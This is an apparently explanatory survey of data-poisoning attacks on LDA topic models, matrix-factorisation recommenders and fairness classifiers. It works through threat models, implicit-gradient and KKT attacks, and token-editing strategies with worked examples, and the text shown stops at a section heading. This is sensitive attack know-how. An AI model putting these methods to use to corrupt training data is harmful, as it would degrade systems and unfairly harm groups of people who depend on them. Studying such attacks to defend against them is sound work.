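# Poisoning attacks on topic models, recommender systems and algorithmic fairness

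## What poisoning means for topics, recommendations and fairness

A poisoning attack changes what a machine-learning system learns by altering or adding to its training data. This data is a collection of past examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, or customers' star ratings of films. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits the examples well. The trained model then handles new cases. Ordinary training treats every example as genuine, so anyone who can add examples to the collection has some influence over the model.

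Attackers can often poison training data without breaking into a system. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out that an attacker usually can't reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data for it, because malware detectors often train on samples from public repositories and decoy machines. Spam filters have the same weakness. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how researchers exploited it in 2008. They generated spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on this spam learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more real mail.

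An evasion attack, by contrast, alters an input to the model without changing the model itself. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords), in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had disguised, mostly by crude means such as cropping or blurring an image. Each disguise helped only one page, whereas poisoning happens during training and its effects stay in the model for everyone who uses it until someone retrains it on clean data. Older papers, including Biggio and colleagues', call attacks on training data "causative" and attacks on a finished model "exploratory".

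Real datasets contain many mistakes that aren't attacks. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) usefully distinguishes these mistakes from poisoning. Noise affects examples at random, with no fixed limit on how many, while a poisoner can corrupt only a limited number but chooses which ones.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

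Poisoning attacks are usually divided by goal into availability attacks and integrity attacks. An availability attack tries to make the model perform so badly overall that nobody can use it. An integrity attack tries to produce particular outputs that suit the attacker, and the model may otherwise work normally. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "untargeted" for availability attacks and "targeted" or "backdoor" for integrity attacks. A backdoor lies dormant until an input contains a hidden trigger.

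An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the type of model and its settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen, though Biggio and colleagues conceded that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the victim's training data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

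An attacker without inside knowledge can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and use it to craft poisoning data that may also harm the target. It is easy to overlook how much the attacker must still know for this to work. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) ran what they called a black-box attack. Their attacker never queries the target but has data from the same distribution as its training set. NIST would call this "gray-box", its term for attacks that fall between white-box and black-box. So "black-box" in a paper's title or abstract does not always mean that an outsider could carry out the attack.

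The attack budget is the limit on how much data the attacker may add or change. Studying an attack without one would be pointless, since an attacker who can swamp the real data can teach the model anything. Li and colleagues' budget for attacks on recommenders has three parts: the ratio α of fake users to real ones, the number of items B that each fake user may rate, and the maximum size Λ of a fake rating, positive or negative. On a site with 10,000 real users, an α of 0.03 allows 300 fake accounts. Other budgets restrict what a poisoned example may look like. Solans and colleagues kept every feature of their added records within the range of values in the real training set, so that no record would stand out as impossible.

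*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, separates dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker falsifies the labels (the answers attached to training examples), from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can change only the inputs and the labels stay correct. This distinction matters for classifiers but has no direct counterpart in an ordinary topic model, because the documents have no labels.

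Poisoning more of the training data generally helps the attacker, but the gain can be small. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the attacker tried to make a model misclassify particular images. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded every time against the easiest targets and about 64% of the time against the hardest. Poisoning 5% raised the success rate against the hardest targets only to about 73%. Some targets remain hard to attack even with more poison, and a success rate averaged over many targets can hide this.

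### What the three kinds of system produce

A topic model summarises a collection of texts that is too large for anyone to read. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Given a newspaper archive, LDA might return one topic in which "hospital" and "patient" have high probabilities and another in which "goal" and "league" do. It might then represent an article about an injured footballer as 40% the first topic and 60% the second. LDA does not name the topics, so an analyst reads the most probable words in each and labels the first "health" and the second "football".

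A recommender predicts what people will like. Collaborative filtering bases these predictions on the recorded behaviour of many users, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all the cells are blank because each user has rated only a tiny part of the catalogue, and the recommender predicts the missing values. Matrix factorisation does this by giving every user and every item a short vector of numbers, then multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If a user's vector is (2, 0.5) and a film's is (2, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Training picks the vectors that best reproduce the known ratings. The film's vector is fitted to the ratings of everyone who rated the film, including fake users, so an attacker's invented ratings can change the predictions for real users.

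A fairness measure is a number that summarizes how a classifier's decisions differ between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. It compares how often each group gets the good outcome (a loan, a job interview, release on bail) or how often the classifier is wrong about members of each group. Much of the literature calls the groups "unprivileged" and "privileged", which the formulas below shorten to u and p.

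### Three ways to measure a gap

Demographic parity is the condition that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate. With Ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction and G for the group, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=u) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=p).$$

Subtracting one side from the other gives the demographic-parity difference. Dividing them gives the disparate-impact ratio:

$$D = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=u)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=p)}.$$

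A ratio of 1 means equal rates. A ratio below 0.8 is usually treated as a warning sign. Solans and colleagues trace this "four-fifths rule" to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination.

Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from the other. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, which is below four-fifths. The lender would have to approve 40 people in the first group to reach 0.8.

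Unlike either of these numbers, equalised odds depends on who could have repaid the loan. It requires equal true-positive rates (among people who merit approval, the share who get it) and equal false-positive rates (among people who don't, the share who get it anyway). The same lender can pass or fail, depending on who was creditworthy. If 30 people in the first group and 50 in the second were creditworthy, and the lender approved exactly those people, both groups have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. Equalised odds then holds, even though the disparate-impact ratio is 0.6. But if 50 people in each group were creditworthy, and all the approvals went to creditworthy people, the true-positive rates are 60% and 100%, so equalised odds fails.

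Solans and colleagues average the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates into a single figure, which they call the average odds difference. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a value of zero does not guarantee equalised odds.

The four-fifths rule recently lost the official backing of the EEOC, the agency it came from. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The change matters little for research on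 poisoning, because 0.8 was always a convention and an attack that lowers the ratio from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same effect whatever the threshold.

### What counts as success

An attacker targeting an ordinary classifier can measure success by counting errors. Biggio and colleagues trained models on 100 examples to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they present, adding a single crafted example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. These were illustrative runs on a very small training set, and the results varied a good deal when they repeated the experiment on random samples. Still, anyone who tests such a model will notice that something is wrong. NIST says more generally that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures because they degrade performance so much.

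A topic model has no error rate to monitor because there is no correct list of topics to compare its output with. The attacker wants to change the topics the analyst reads, either by removing a word that should be prominent in a topic or by moving an unrelated word near the top. The analyst can judge the topics only by whether they look plausible, so a competent attacker will aim for plausible changes.

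A recommender has an error rate, but many attackers want to move particular items rather than raise it. A film's producer may want that film to be recommended more, or a rival's less. The average error over thousands of other films might hardly change, and the producer would prefer that it didn't. Li and colleagues included this preference as an option in the attacker's objective, which then rewards the attack for raising the chosen item and penalises it for disturbing other predictions.

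Fairness attacks can be even harder to spot from the usual figures. The lender in the earlier example approved exactly the 30 and 50 creditworthy applicants in the two groups. If poisoned data led the model to turn down five creditworthy people in the first group and approve five bad risks in the second, accuracy over the 200 applicants would fall from 100% to 95%. The approval rates would become 25% and 55%, widening the gap from 20 points to 30 and lowering the ratio from 0.6 to about 0.45. A bank that watches only accuracy might attribute the drop to a bad month. Solans and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real records of criminal defendants, where their attack increased unfairness with a more modest effect on accuracy.

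In the standard taxonomy, a fairness attack is closest to an integrity attack, because the attacker wants the model to produce particular outcomes and stay in use. But it harms a whole social group, whereas most targeted attacks in the literature aim at a handful of chosen inputs. The most similar attack in NIST's list is "subpopulation poisoning", which targets everyone who shares certain features.

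### From support vector machines to fairness

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Zhao and colleagues instead credit Barreno and co-workers with introducing the idea. The attacks in this line of work build on Biggio and colleagues' 2012 paper on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The paper showed how to calculate a harmful training example instead of guessing at one, using the implicit gradient, which measures how the trained model would change if the attacker slightly changed a training example.

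Mei and Zhu then applied the same idea to topic models in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2015), and Li and colleagues applied it to matrix factorisation in 2016. In 2020 Solans, Biggio and Castillo returned to classifiers, Biggio's original target, but had the attacker maximise the gap between groups instead of the number of mistakes.

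## How an attacker computes which data to add

To calculate which data would do the most harm, an attacker has to predict how each possible choice would change the trained model. This makes the attack a bilevel problem, meaning that the attacker's optimisation problem contains another, the learner's training, as a constraint.

### One optimisation problem inside another

Let D be the clean training data, z the poisoned examples and θ the model's parameters. Training picks the θ that minimises a loss L, a number that measures how badly the model fits its training examples. The attacker picks z from Z, the set of choices that the attack budget allows, so as to maximise some objective A:

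$$\max_{z \in Z} \; A(\hat\theta(z)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta(z) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup z).$$

The lower level, after "subject to", is ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ̂(z). In the upper level, the attacker optimizes A, which might be the trained model's error on a validation set (clean examples kept out of training), the predicted rating of a particular film, or the gap between two groups' approval rates. In each case, z affects A only through the trained parameters.

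*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), published in the same year as their attack on LDA, puts attacks in this form for a broad family of learners. The attacker minimises the sum of a "risk", which measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, and an "effort", which measures how much the data has changed. This closely resembles machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs the best possible lesson. The attack is white-box, a strong assumption that Mei and Zhu offered as a starting point.

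Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them. Most attacks therefore start with some poison and use a gradient to improve it in small steps, which may not lead to the best possible poison.

### The implicit gradient

The gradient of A with respect to z is the direction in which a small change to the poison raises A fastest. An attacker can compute it from the optimality conditions after a single training run. The attacker could also estimate it by changing one number in the poison at a time, retraining, and measuring the change in A. A spam filter may use 5,000 word counts per email, however, so one step for one poisoned email would take 5,000 training runs.

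At the minimum of a smooth loss, the slope is zero in every direction:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, z) = 0.$$

If the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), only one θ satisfies this equation, so the attacker can replace the training step with the equation without changing the problem. For learners with constraints, the attacker uses a longer list of equations and inequalities, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, but the reasoning is the same.

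Now suppose the attacker changes z slightly and the learner retrains. The slope must be zero again at the new minimum. The change in z alters the slope directly, and the parameters must shift by just enough to cancel that effect:

$$H\,\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial z} + M = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L, \quad M = \nabla^2_{\theta z} L.$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves. M records how much the slope changes with z while the parameters stay put. Solving this linear system gives the implicit gradient:

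$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial z} = -H^{-1} M.$$

Where the loss curves gently, H is small and its inverse is large, so a little poison moves the parameters a long way. The formula fails if H has no inverse. Adding a ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared parameters, to a convex loss guarantees that H has an inverse.

The chain rule then connects the parameters to the attacker's objective:

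$$\nabla_z A = -M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta A.$$

This multiplication takes less computation if the attacker first solves one linear system, Hv = ∇A (with the gradient taken over θ), and then reuses the vector v for every poisoned example.

Finally, the attacker takes a step of size η and returns to the permitted set:

$$z \leftarrow \Pi_Z\left(z + \eta\, \nabla_z A\right).$$

The projection Π replaces any forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. If a pixel must lie between 0 and 1 and the step takes it to 1.3, the projection sets it to 1. The attacker then retrains the model on the new data and repeats the calculation.

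### A worked example

A model with one parameter shows every step. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, with slope θ, to the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2), using a ridge penalty of 1. The attacker adds one point, (1, y), and controls only y. The training loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\left[(\theta-1)^2 + (2\theta-2)^2 + (\theta-y)^2 + \theta^2\right].$$

Its derivative with respect to θ is 7θ − 5 − y. Setting that to zero gives a learned slope of (5 + y)/7, so raising y by 1 raises the slope by 1/7. The implicit formula gives the same answer without solving for the slope. The second derivative H is 7 and the cross-derivative M is −1, so the formula gives −(1/7) × (−1) = 1/7.

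Let the attacker's objective be half the squared error at a validation point (1, 1), or ½(θ̂ − 1)². If y starts at 0, the slope is 5/7 and the objective is 2/49, or about 0.041. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective with respect to y is (5/7 − 1) × 1/7 = −2/49. The gradient is negative, so the attacker lowers y to raise the objective. If the budget allows values down to −2, repeated steps bring y to −2, and the projection keeps it from going lower. The slope is now 3/7 and the objective is 8/49, or about 0.163, four times its starting value.

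A straight-line extrapolation from the first gradient to y = −2 would have given only 0.122. The objective gets steeper as y moves away, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step.

| Poison value y | Learned slope | Half the squared error at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/7 | 0.163 |
| 0 | 5/7 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 13/7 | 0.367 |

In this example, the starting value can also keep the attacker from finding the most damaging y. Suppose the budget allows any y from −2 to 8. An attacker who starts at 0 still moves down to −2 and stops, although 8 would do more than twice the damage. One who starts at 3 moves up to 8. One who starts at exactly 2 never moves because the gradient there is zero, even though that poison cancels the effect of the penalty and makes the model perfect at the validation point.

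### What the attacker counts as effort

Mei and Zhu's experiments show that the best attack depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. They used records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to these records slopes downward by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and their hypothetical attacker wanted to hide the trend. When effort was the sum of squared changes, the best attack altered every year's figure so that the line pivoted until it was flat. When effort was the sum of absolute changes, the best attack also flattened the line, but it altered only the last year's figure, by a large amount. An analyst looking for odd values would be far more likely to catch the second attack.

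In another test, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The obvious method, deleting the word from all 4,601 training emails, took 390 units of effort. The Mei and Zhu method took 232. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer distinguished the two. These attackers could edit the features of the whole training set, which is much more power than being able to add a few examples, so the results are weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

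### Influence functions

Statisticians derived the same quantity for another purpose and called it the influence function. It estimates, without refitting the model, how a fitted model would change if one training example changed slightly. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used it to build the influence attack, a version of the projected gradient method above with several improvements.

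The researchers tested the improved attack on support vector machines trained after discarding the most unusual 5% of examples in each class. On a spam filter trained on Enron emails, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 21%, whichever of five filtering methods the defender used. A simpler version of the attack never raised the error rate above 10%. Even the improved version had almost no effect on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s.

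Each step requires a new training run, solving a linear system with as many unknowns as the model has parameters, and a projection. The Enron filter has about 5,100 parameters, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries. A classifier of film reviews in the same paper has almost 90,000 parameters and a Hessian with 8 billion entries. The usual solution is the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, not the full matrix. Even so, the influence attack was too slow for the film reviews.

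Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, the attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. The attacker then computes two gradients per step instead of hundreds. But the theorem allows fractional copies of a point, so it doesn't by itself cover an attacker who must add a fixed whole number of examples from each class, as Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*.

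### Differentiating through the training run

The attacker can also skip the optimality conditions and differentiate the training procedure itself. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance α down the slope of the loss. Each update depends on the poison, so the derivative of the parameters builds up from one update to the next:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial z} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial z} - \alpha M_t.$$

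In the ridge example with α = 0.1, the derivative is 0.1 after one update, 0.13 after two and 0.139 after three, and it converges to 1/7, or about 0.143. An attacker can therefore approximate the derivative with little computation by following only the first few updates. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) classifies the "back-gradient" attack of Muñoz-González et al. (2017) as a method of this kind.

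This approach, called unrolling, doesn't require a convex loss or a model that has reached its optimum. But the efficient way to compute the derivative is to work backwards through training, so the attacker must store or reconstruct the model's state at every update.

Recent work has made this calculation much less computationally demanding. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY, a data structure for computing exact derivatives through thousands of training steps in models with billions of parameters. The paper used these derivatives to select good training data. In one competition, its selection for CLIP, a model that links images to text, improved performance twice as much as the previous leader's selection did. An attacker can use the same calculation to select data that harms a model by reversing the sign of A.

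However, exact derivatives were not enough, because with standard training routines the final result responded so unevenly to small changes that the gradient was often a poor guide. Redesigning training to be "metasmooth" addressed this by making the result vary more evenly. A developer can redesign training, but a poisoner usually has to take the victim's routine as it is.

### Choosing the parameters first

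In the "KKT attack" of Koh and colleagues, the attacker first picks a harmful model and then looks for poison that would produce it, rather than starting with the poison and predicting the resulting model.

In the ridge example, suppose the attacker wants a slope of 3/7. At that slope, the clean data and the penalty contribute 6 × 3/7 − 5 = −17/7 to the derivative of the loss, and the poison contributes 3/7 − y. The two must sum to zero, so y = −2. This calculation requires no Hessian or retraining. A slope of 0 would require y = −5, which is outside the budget. In such cases, the attacker looks for permitted poison that brings the sum as close to zero as possible.

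The hard part is choosing target parameters that the attack can achieve. A small amount of poison can't outweigh the clean data, so it can't produce parameters that fit that data badly. Koh and colleagues generated candidates by training models on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of some test examples, then tried 48 of them on the Enron filter. The KKT attack reached an error rate of 17% in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes, even with a graphics processor. The KKT attack was also fast enough to use on the film reviews, where it raised the error rate from 12% to 28%.

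This speed depends on the victim being a support vector machine, for which the matching problem is convex. The problem isn't convex for logistic regression, and Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) found in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that the KKT attack could fail badly there. They proposed adding poison one example at a time, always choosing the example on which the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's. They proved that, for convex learners with suitable regularisation, the trained model gets ever closer to any target that some training data could produce.

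In one test on census records, Suya and colleagues tried to make the model misclassify a cluster of low-income people as high earners. Adding 1,630 poisoned records to about 15,700 real ones reduced accuracy on that cluster to 0.5%. The KKT attack, with the same target and the same number of records, left it at 95.8%. An addition of about 10% is large, but Suya and colleagues also derived a minimum number of poisoned examples for reaching a given target. In a similar test on a support vector machine, their attack used 1,866 examples and the minimum was 1,667, so no method could have reached the target with many fewer.

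An attacker who wants to cause general harm can also make the calculation much easier by maximising the training loss instead of the error on clean data, because both levels of the problem then use the same function. This shortcut does not help an attacker who wants to promote one film or widen the gap between two groups.

### Where the method strains

The first step of the derivation fails for neural networks. Their training loss isn't convex, so many parameter settings satisfy the optimality conditions, and the equation no longer identifies the model that training will produce. The same problem arises with LDA and matrix factorisation, where attackers use approximations. Lu and colleagues observed that earlier attacks on classifiers either depended on convexity or were too slow for large networks, often because they crafted poisoned examples one by one. Their attack trains a second network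 to generate tens of thousands of poisoned images at a time, alternating between updates to the attacker and the learner. They report that it did significantly more damage than earlier methods and ran at least ten times faster.

Flat regions in the loss cause problems even for convex models. A support vector machine has zero loss on any example that it classifies correctly and that lies outside the margin, so moving such an example slightly doesn't change the loss, and the gradient is zero. The loss also consists of straight segments, which have no curvature, so its Hessian is all zeros and gives the attacker little useful information. Koh and colleagues replaced the sharp corners between segments with a smooth curve.

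Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, give a more general method for convex learners whose loss has corners or whose best parameters aren't unique. It smooths the learner's problem in two ways, averages information from gradients at several nearby points, and gradually removes the smoothing. They tested it on small synthetic regression problems in which the attacker could change the values that the model learns to predict. The attack raised the validation error from 8.5 to about 17, whereas the best of 2,000 random changes raised it to 11.3. They describe the permitted change as 3% of the data's magnitude, but that limit applies to squared length. The limit on ordinary length is about 17%, so the doubling is less surprising.

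Much real data is discrete, but gradient steps can produce fractional values, such as an email that contains a word 2.4 times. Attackers commonly optimise as if fractions were allowed and round afterwards, sometimes at random. Rounding can spoil the attack. In the Enron experiments, it occasionally turned a word count of 0.01 into 1, which made the poisoned email fit the model so badly that a filter caught it.

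Categorical features, such as a house's neighbourhood, are harder still because they have no intermediate values. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for each category. A leading commercial solver could find the optimum only for cases with one poisoned example and at most two numerical and two categorical features. The paper's practical method is a heuristic that adjusts the numerical features with a local optimiser, then switches each poisoned example to the categories that push its prediction furthest off. On house prices with 19 categorical features, it raised the error on unseen data by 4% to 6% more than an earlier attack that left the categories alone. The gain on healthcare data was smaller, between about 1% and 4%.

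The derivation also assumes that the learner's settings are fixed, but a defender may choose the strength of the penalty after the poisoned data is added. Costa and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Carnerero-Cano and co-workers in which the chosen penalty grew as the amount of poison increased. The larger penalty partly offset the attack but also pushed the model's parameters towards zero.

Dependence on the starting point, the problem in the ridge example, matters most to anyone using these attacks to judge a system's safety, because an attack that gets stuck gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. For logistic regression, Costa and colleagues rewrite the bilevel problem exactly as a single problem whose only difficult parts are products of two bounded variables. A general-purpose solver can then calculate an upper bound on the damage that any attack within the budget could do.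 On eight datasets, their version produced much tighter upper bounds than the standard one in the same time, but proving that an attack was the worst possible remained difficult.

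## Changing the topics that LDA finds

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) uses no labels, so an attacker can change only which words appear in which documents. Mei and Zhu (2015) showed how to calculate those changes. The usual procedure for fitting LDA stops where three sets of equations hold. These equations link every word count to every topic, so the attacker can use them as the previous section used the zero-slope condition.

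### How LDA represents a collection

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, built the model around an imaginary process that writes documents at random. In the version that Mei and Zhu attacked, the process has three steps:

1. For each topic, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
2. For each document, draw its topic proportions, such as 70% health and 30% football.
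3. For each position in the document, pick a topic according to those proportions, then pick a word according to that topic's probabilities.

The draws in the first two steps come from Dirichlet distributions, which produce sets of positive numbers that add up to one. The user chooses the number of topics, K, and two settings, a and b. The setting a influences how evenly documents spread over topics, and b influences how evenly topics spread over words. The setting b also guarantees that every word, including the one an attacker wants to promote, has at least a little weight in every topic.

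LDA represents each document only as a list of word counts, without regard to word order, so an attacker can add a word anywhere in the text with the same effect on the topics. Only a human reader would notice that the altered sentence no longer makes sense.

Fitting LDA runs the process backwards, from the words to the topics that probably produced them. An exact calculation is infeasible because it would have to consider every way of assigning topics to tokens (individual occurrences of words). With 50 topics, a document of 100 tokens has 50^100 possible assignments, a number with 170 digits.

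Variational inference replaces the exact answer with a simpler distribution that treats all the unknowns as independent, then adjusts it to be as close as possible to the true one. Blei and Lafferty, in *Topic Models*, describe the procedure. It keeps track of three kinds of number:

- φ is the share of each token of word v in document d that the model credits to topic k.
- γ is the weight of topic k in document d.
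- λ is the weight of word v in topic k.

If n is the number of times word v occurs in document d, the fitted values satisfy

$$\lambda_{kv} = b + \sum_d n_{dv}\,\varphi_{dvk},$$

$$\gamma_{dk} = a + \sum_v n_{dv}\,\varphi_{dvk},$$

$$\varphi_{dvk} \propto \exp\left\{\Psi(\gamma_{dk}) + \Psi(\lambda_{kv}) - \Psi(S_k)\right\}, \qquad S_k = \sum_v \lambda_{kv}.$$

The first equation sets a word's weight in a topic to b plus the topic's shares of that word's tokens, summed across the collection. The second computes a topic's weight in a document with a similar sum over that document's tokens. In the third, Ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers, so a token's share for a topic is roughly proportional to the topic's weight in the document multiplied by the word's probability in the topic.

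Suppose a document gives one topic nine times the weight of another, and a word is equally probable in both. Each token of that word is then split between the topics in the ratio 9 to 1, so it counts 0.9 towards the first. If the word is 20 times as probable in the second topic, the ratio becomes 9 to 20 and each token counts only about 0.31 towards the first. A word is therefore harder to move into a topic when it is already much more probable in another.

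The computer starts from a guess and updates the three sets of numbers in turn until they stop changing. The analyst then reads each topic's most probable words, where the probability of word v in topic k is

$$p_{kv} = \frac{\lambda_{kv}}{S_k}.$$

Different starting guesses can lead to different solutions, all of which satisfy the equations. Blei and Lafferty recommend building the first guess from a few randomly chosen documents and restarting several times to find a good solution. An attacker who calculates the effect of poison from one solution relies on the victim's run ending near it.

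### Target topics and limits on editing

The attacker fits LDA to the clean collection and then chooses target topics for the analyst to see instead. Mei and Zhu's targets stayed close to the original topics. For example, a target might copy an original topic but raise one word's probability from 0.0005 to 0.02.

The attacker then needs a measure of how far the fitted topics are from the targets. Mei and Zhu used an epsilon-insensitive squared loss, which ignores any gap smaller than a tolerance ε and squares the rest. With p* for the target probabilities, it has the form

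$$R = \tfrac12 \sum_{k,v} \max\left(0,\; |p_{kv} - p^*_{kv}| - \varepsilon\right)^2.$$

If ε is 0.001, a word that misses its target by 0.0008 adds nothing to the loss. This suits an attacker who cares about a few prominent words, because any edit slightly changes the probabilities of thousands of others. With an ordinary squared loss, the attacker would use part of the budget to correct those changes. The tolerance ε can't be too large, however, or a word that is just short of the top ten will also add nothing to the loss.

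The attacker may add or remove tokens within two limits, one on the whole collection and one on each document:

$$\sum_{d,v} |n'_{dv} - n_{dv}| \le B, \qquad \sum_v |n'_{dv} - n_{dv}| \le B_d \;\text{ for every } d.$$

Here n′ is a count after editing and can't be negative. The limit on each document keeps the attacker from adding hundreds of copies of a word to one document, which any reader would notice. It also means the attacker needs enough suitable documents, which is a real constraint if the topic is narrow.

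Minimising R under these limits is another bilevel problem, with LDA as the inner problem. Mei and Zhu treated the word counts as real numbers during the optimisation, which the LDA equations allow. The attacker improves the counts with the projected gradient steps described earlier, refitting LDA each time, and converts them back to whole numbers at the end.

Careless rounding can undo the attack. If the optimiser adds 0.4 of a token to each of 500 documents, the total is 200 tokens, but rounding each count to the nearest whole number removes them all. The attacker has to add one whole token to each of about 200 of the documents instead.

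### A gradient without a huge matrix

The attacker can get the gradient from the implicit-function calculation in the previous section. The matrix to invert is now the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each LDA equation with respect to each unknown, and it is enormous. For example, Blei and Lafferty fitted 50 topics to 21,434 articles from the journal *Science*, using a vocabulary of 10,000 terms. That model has 500,000 word weights and more than a million document weights. A Jacobian for these weights would have about 2.5 trillion entries, and the token shares would add many more.

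Mei and Zhu used a shortcut that avoids inverting this matrix. The structure of the equations shows why a good approximation may not need the inverse. Collect all the unknowns in a vector x and write the three sets of equations as x = F(x, n). Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dx}{dn} = (I - F_x)^{-1} F_n = F_n + F_x F_n + F_x^2 F_n + \cdots$$

The first term is the immediate effect of an extra token, before the model revises anything else. The extra token adds φ to the word's weight in each topic. The later terms follow the consequences: the word becomes more probable in some topics, which changes the shares of its other tokens, which changes the weights again. Keeping only the first term amounts to holding the assignments fixed, and it gives a formula that needs no matrix at all:

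$$\frac{\partial p_{kv}}{\partial n_{dv}} \approx \frac{\varphi_{dvk}\,(1 - p_{kv})}{S_k}.$$

Statisticians were working on related calculations at the time. *Covariance Matrices and Influence Scores for Mean Field Variational Bayes* (2015) gives a method for measuring how much each data point affects a model fitted by variational inference. Its computing time grows only linearly with the number of data points. The paper leaves LDA to future work.

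### Why the choice of documents matters

In the approximate formula, only φ, the share of the new token that goes to the target topic, differs between documents. To see how much this matters, suppose a topic has a total weight of 10,000 and the attacker's word has a weight of 5 in it, so the word's probability is 0.0005. The attacker wants to raise that to 0.02.

In a document mainly about the topic, an added token might count 0.9. Holding the assignments fixed, n added tokens give a probability of

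$$\frac{5 + 0.9n}{10{,}000 + 0.9n},$$

which reaches 0.02 at about 220 tokens. In a document mainly about something else, the same token might count only 0.1, and the attacker would need about 2,000.

The difference grows once the model can revise its assignments. Suppose there are two topics of equal size, the word starts with a weight of 5 in each, and the edited documents keep their topic proportions. Tokens added to on-topic documents make the word more typical of the target topic, so that topic receives a larger share of each token. Tokens added to off-topic documents mostly make the word more typical of the other topic, so the target topic receives even less than 0.1 of each.

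| Target topic's share of the document | Tokens needed, assignments fixed | Tokens needed, assignments revised |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 220 | about 200 |
| 60% | about 330 | about 210 |
| 10% | about 2,000 | 2,000 add less than 1 to the word's weight |

In this example, editing off-topic documents has almost no effect, while editing a document that is only 60% about the target topic works nearly as well as editing one that is 90% about it. Real collections have more topics and more complicated word patterns, but the attacker's basic strategy is simply to put the word in documents that are already about the topic.

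The arithmetic also shows why an attacker needs far fewer tokens when the target is close to the original topics. To move ten such words into the topic, each with a probability of 0.02, the attacker would need about 2,700 tokens at 0.9 each, around 12 times as many as for one word. The increase is more than tenfold because the added words enlarge the topic, so each one needs more weight to reach the same probability.

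### Experiments on debates, news and wishes

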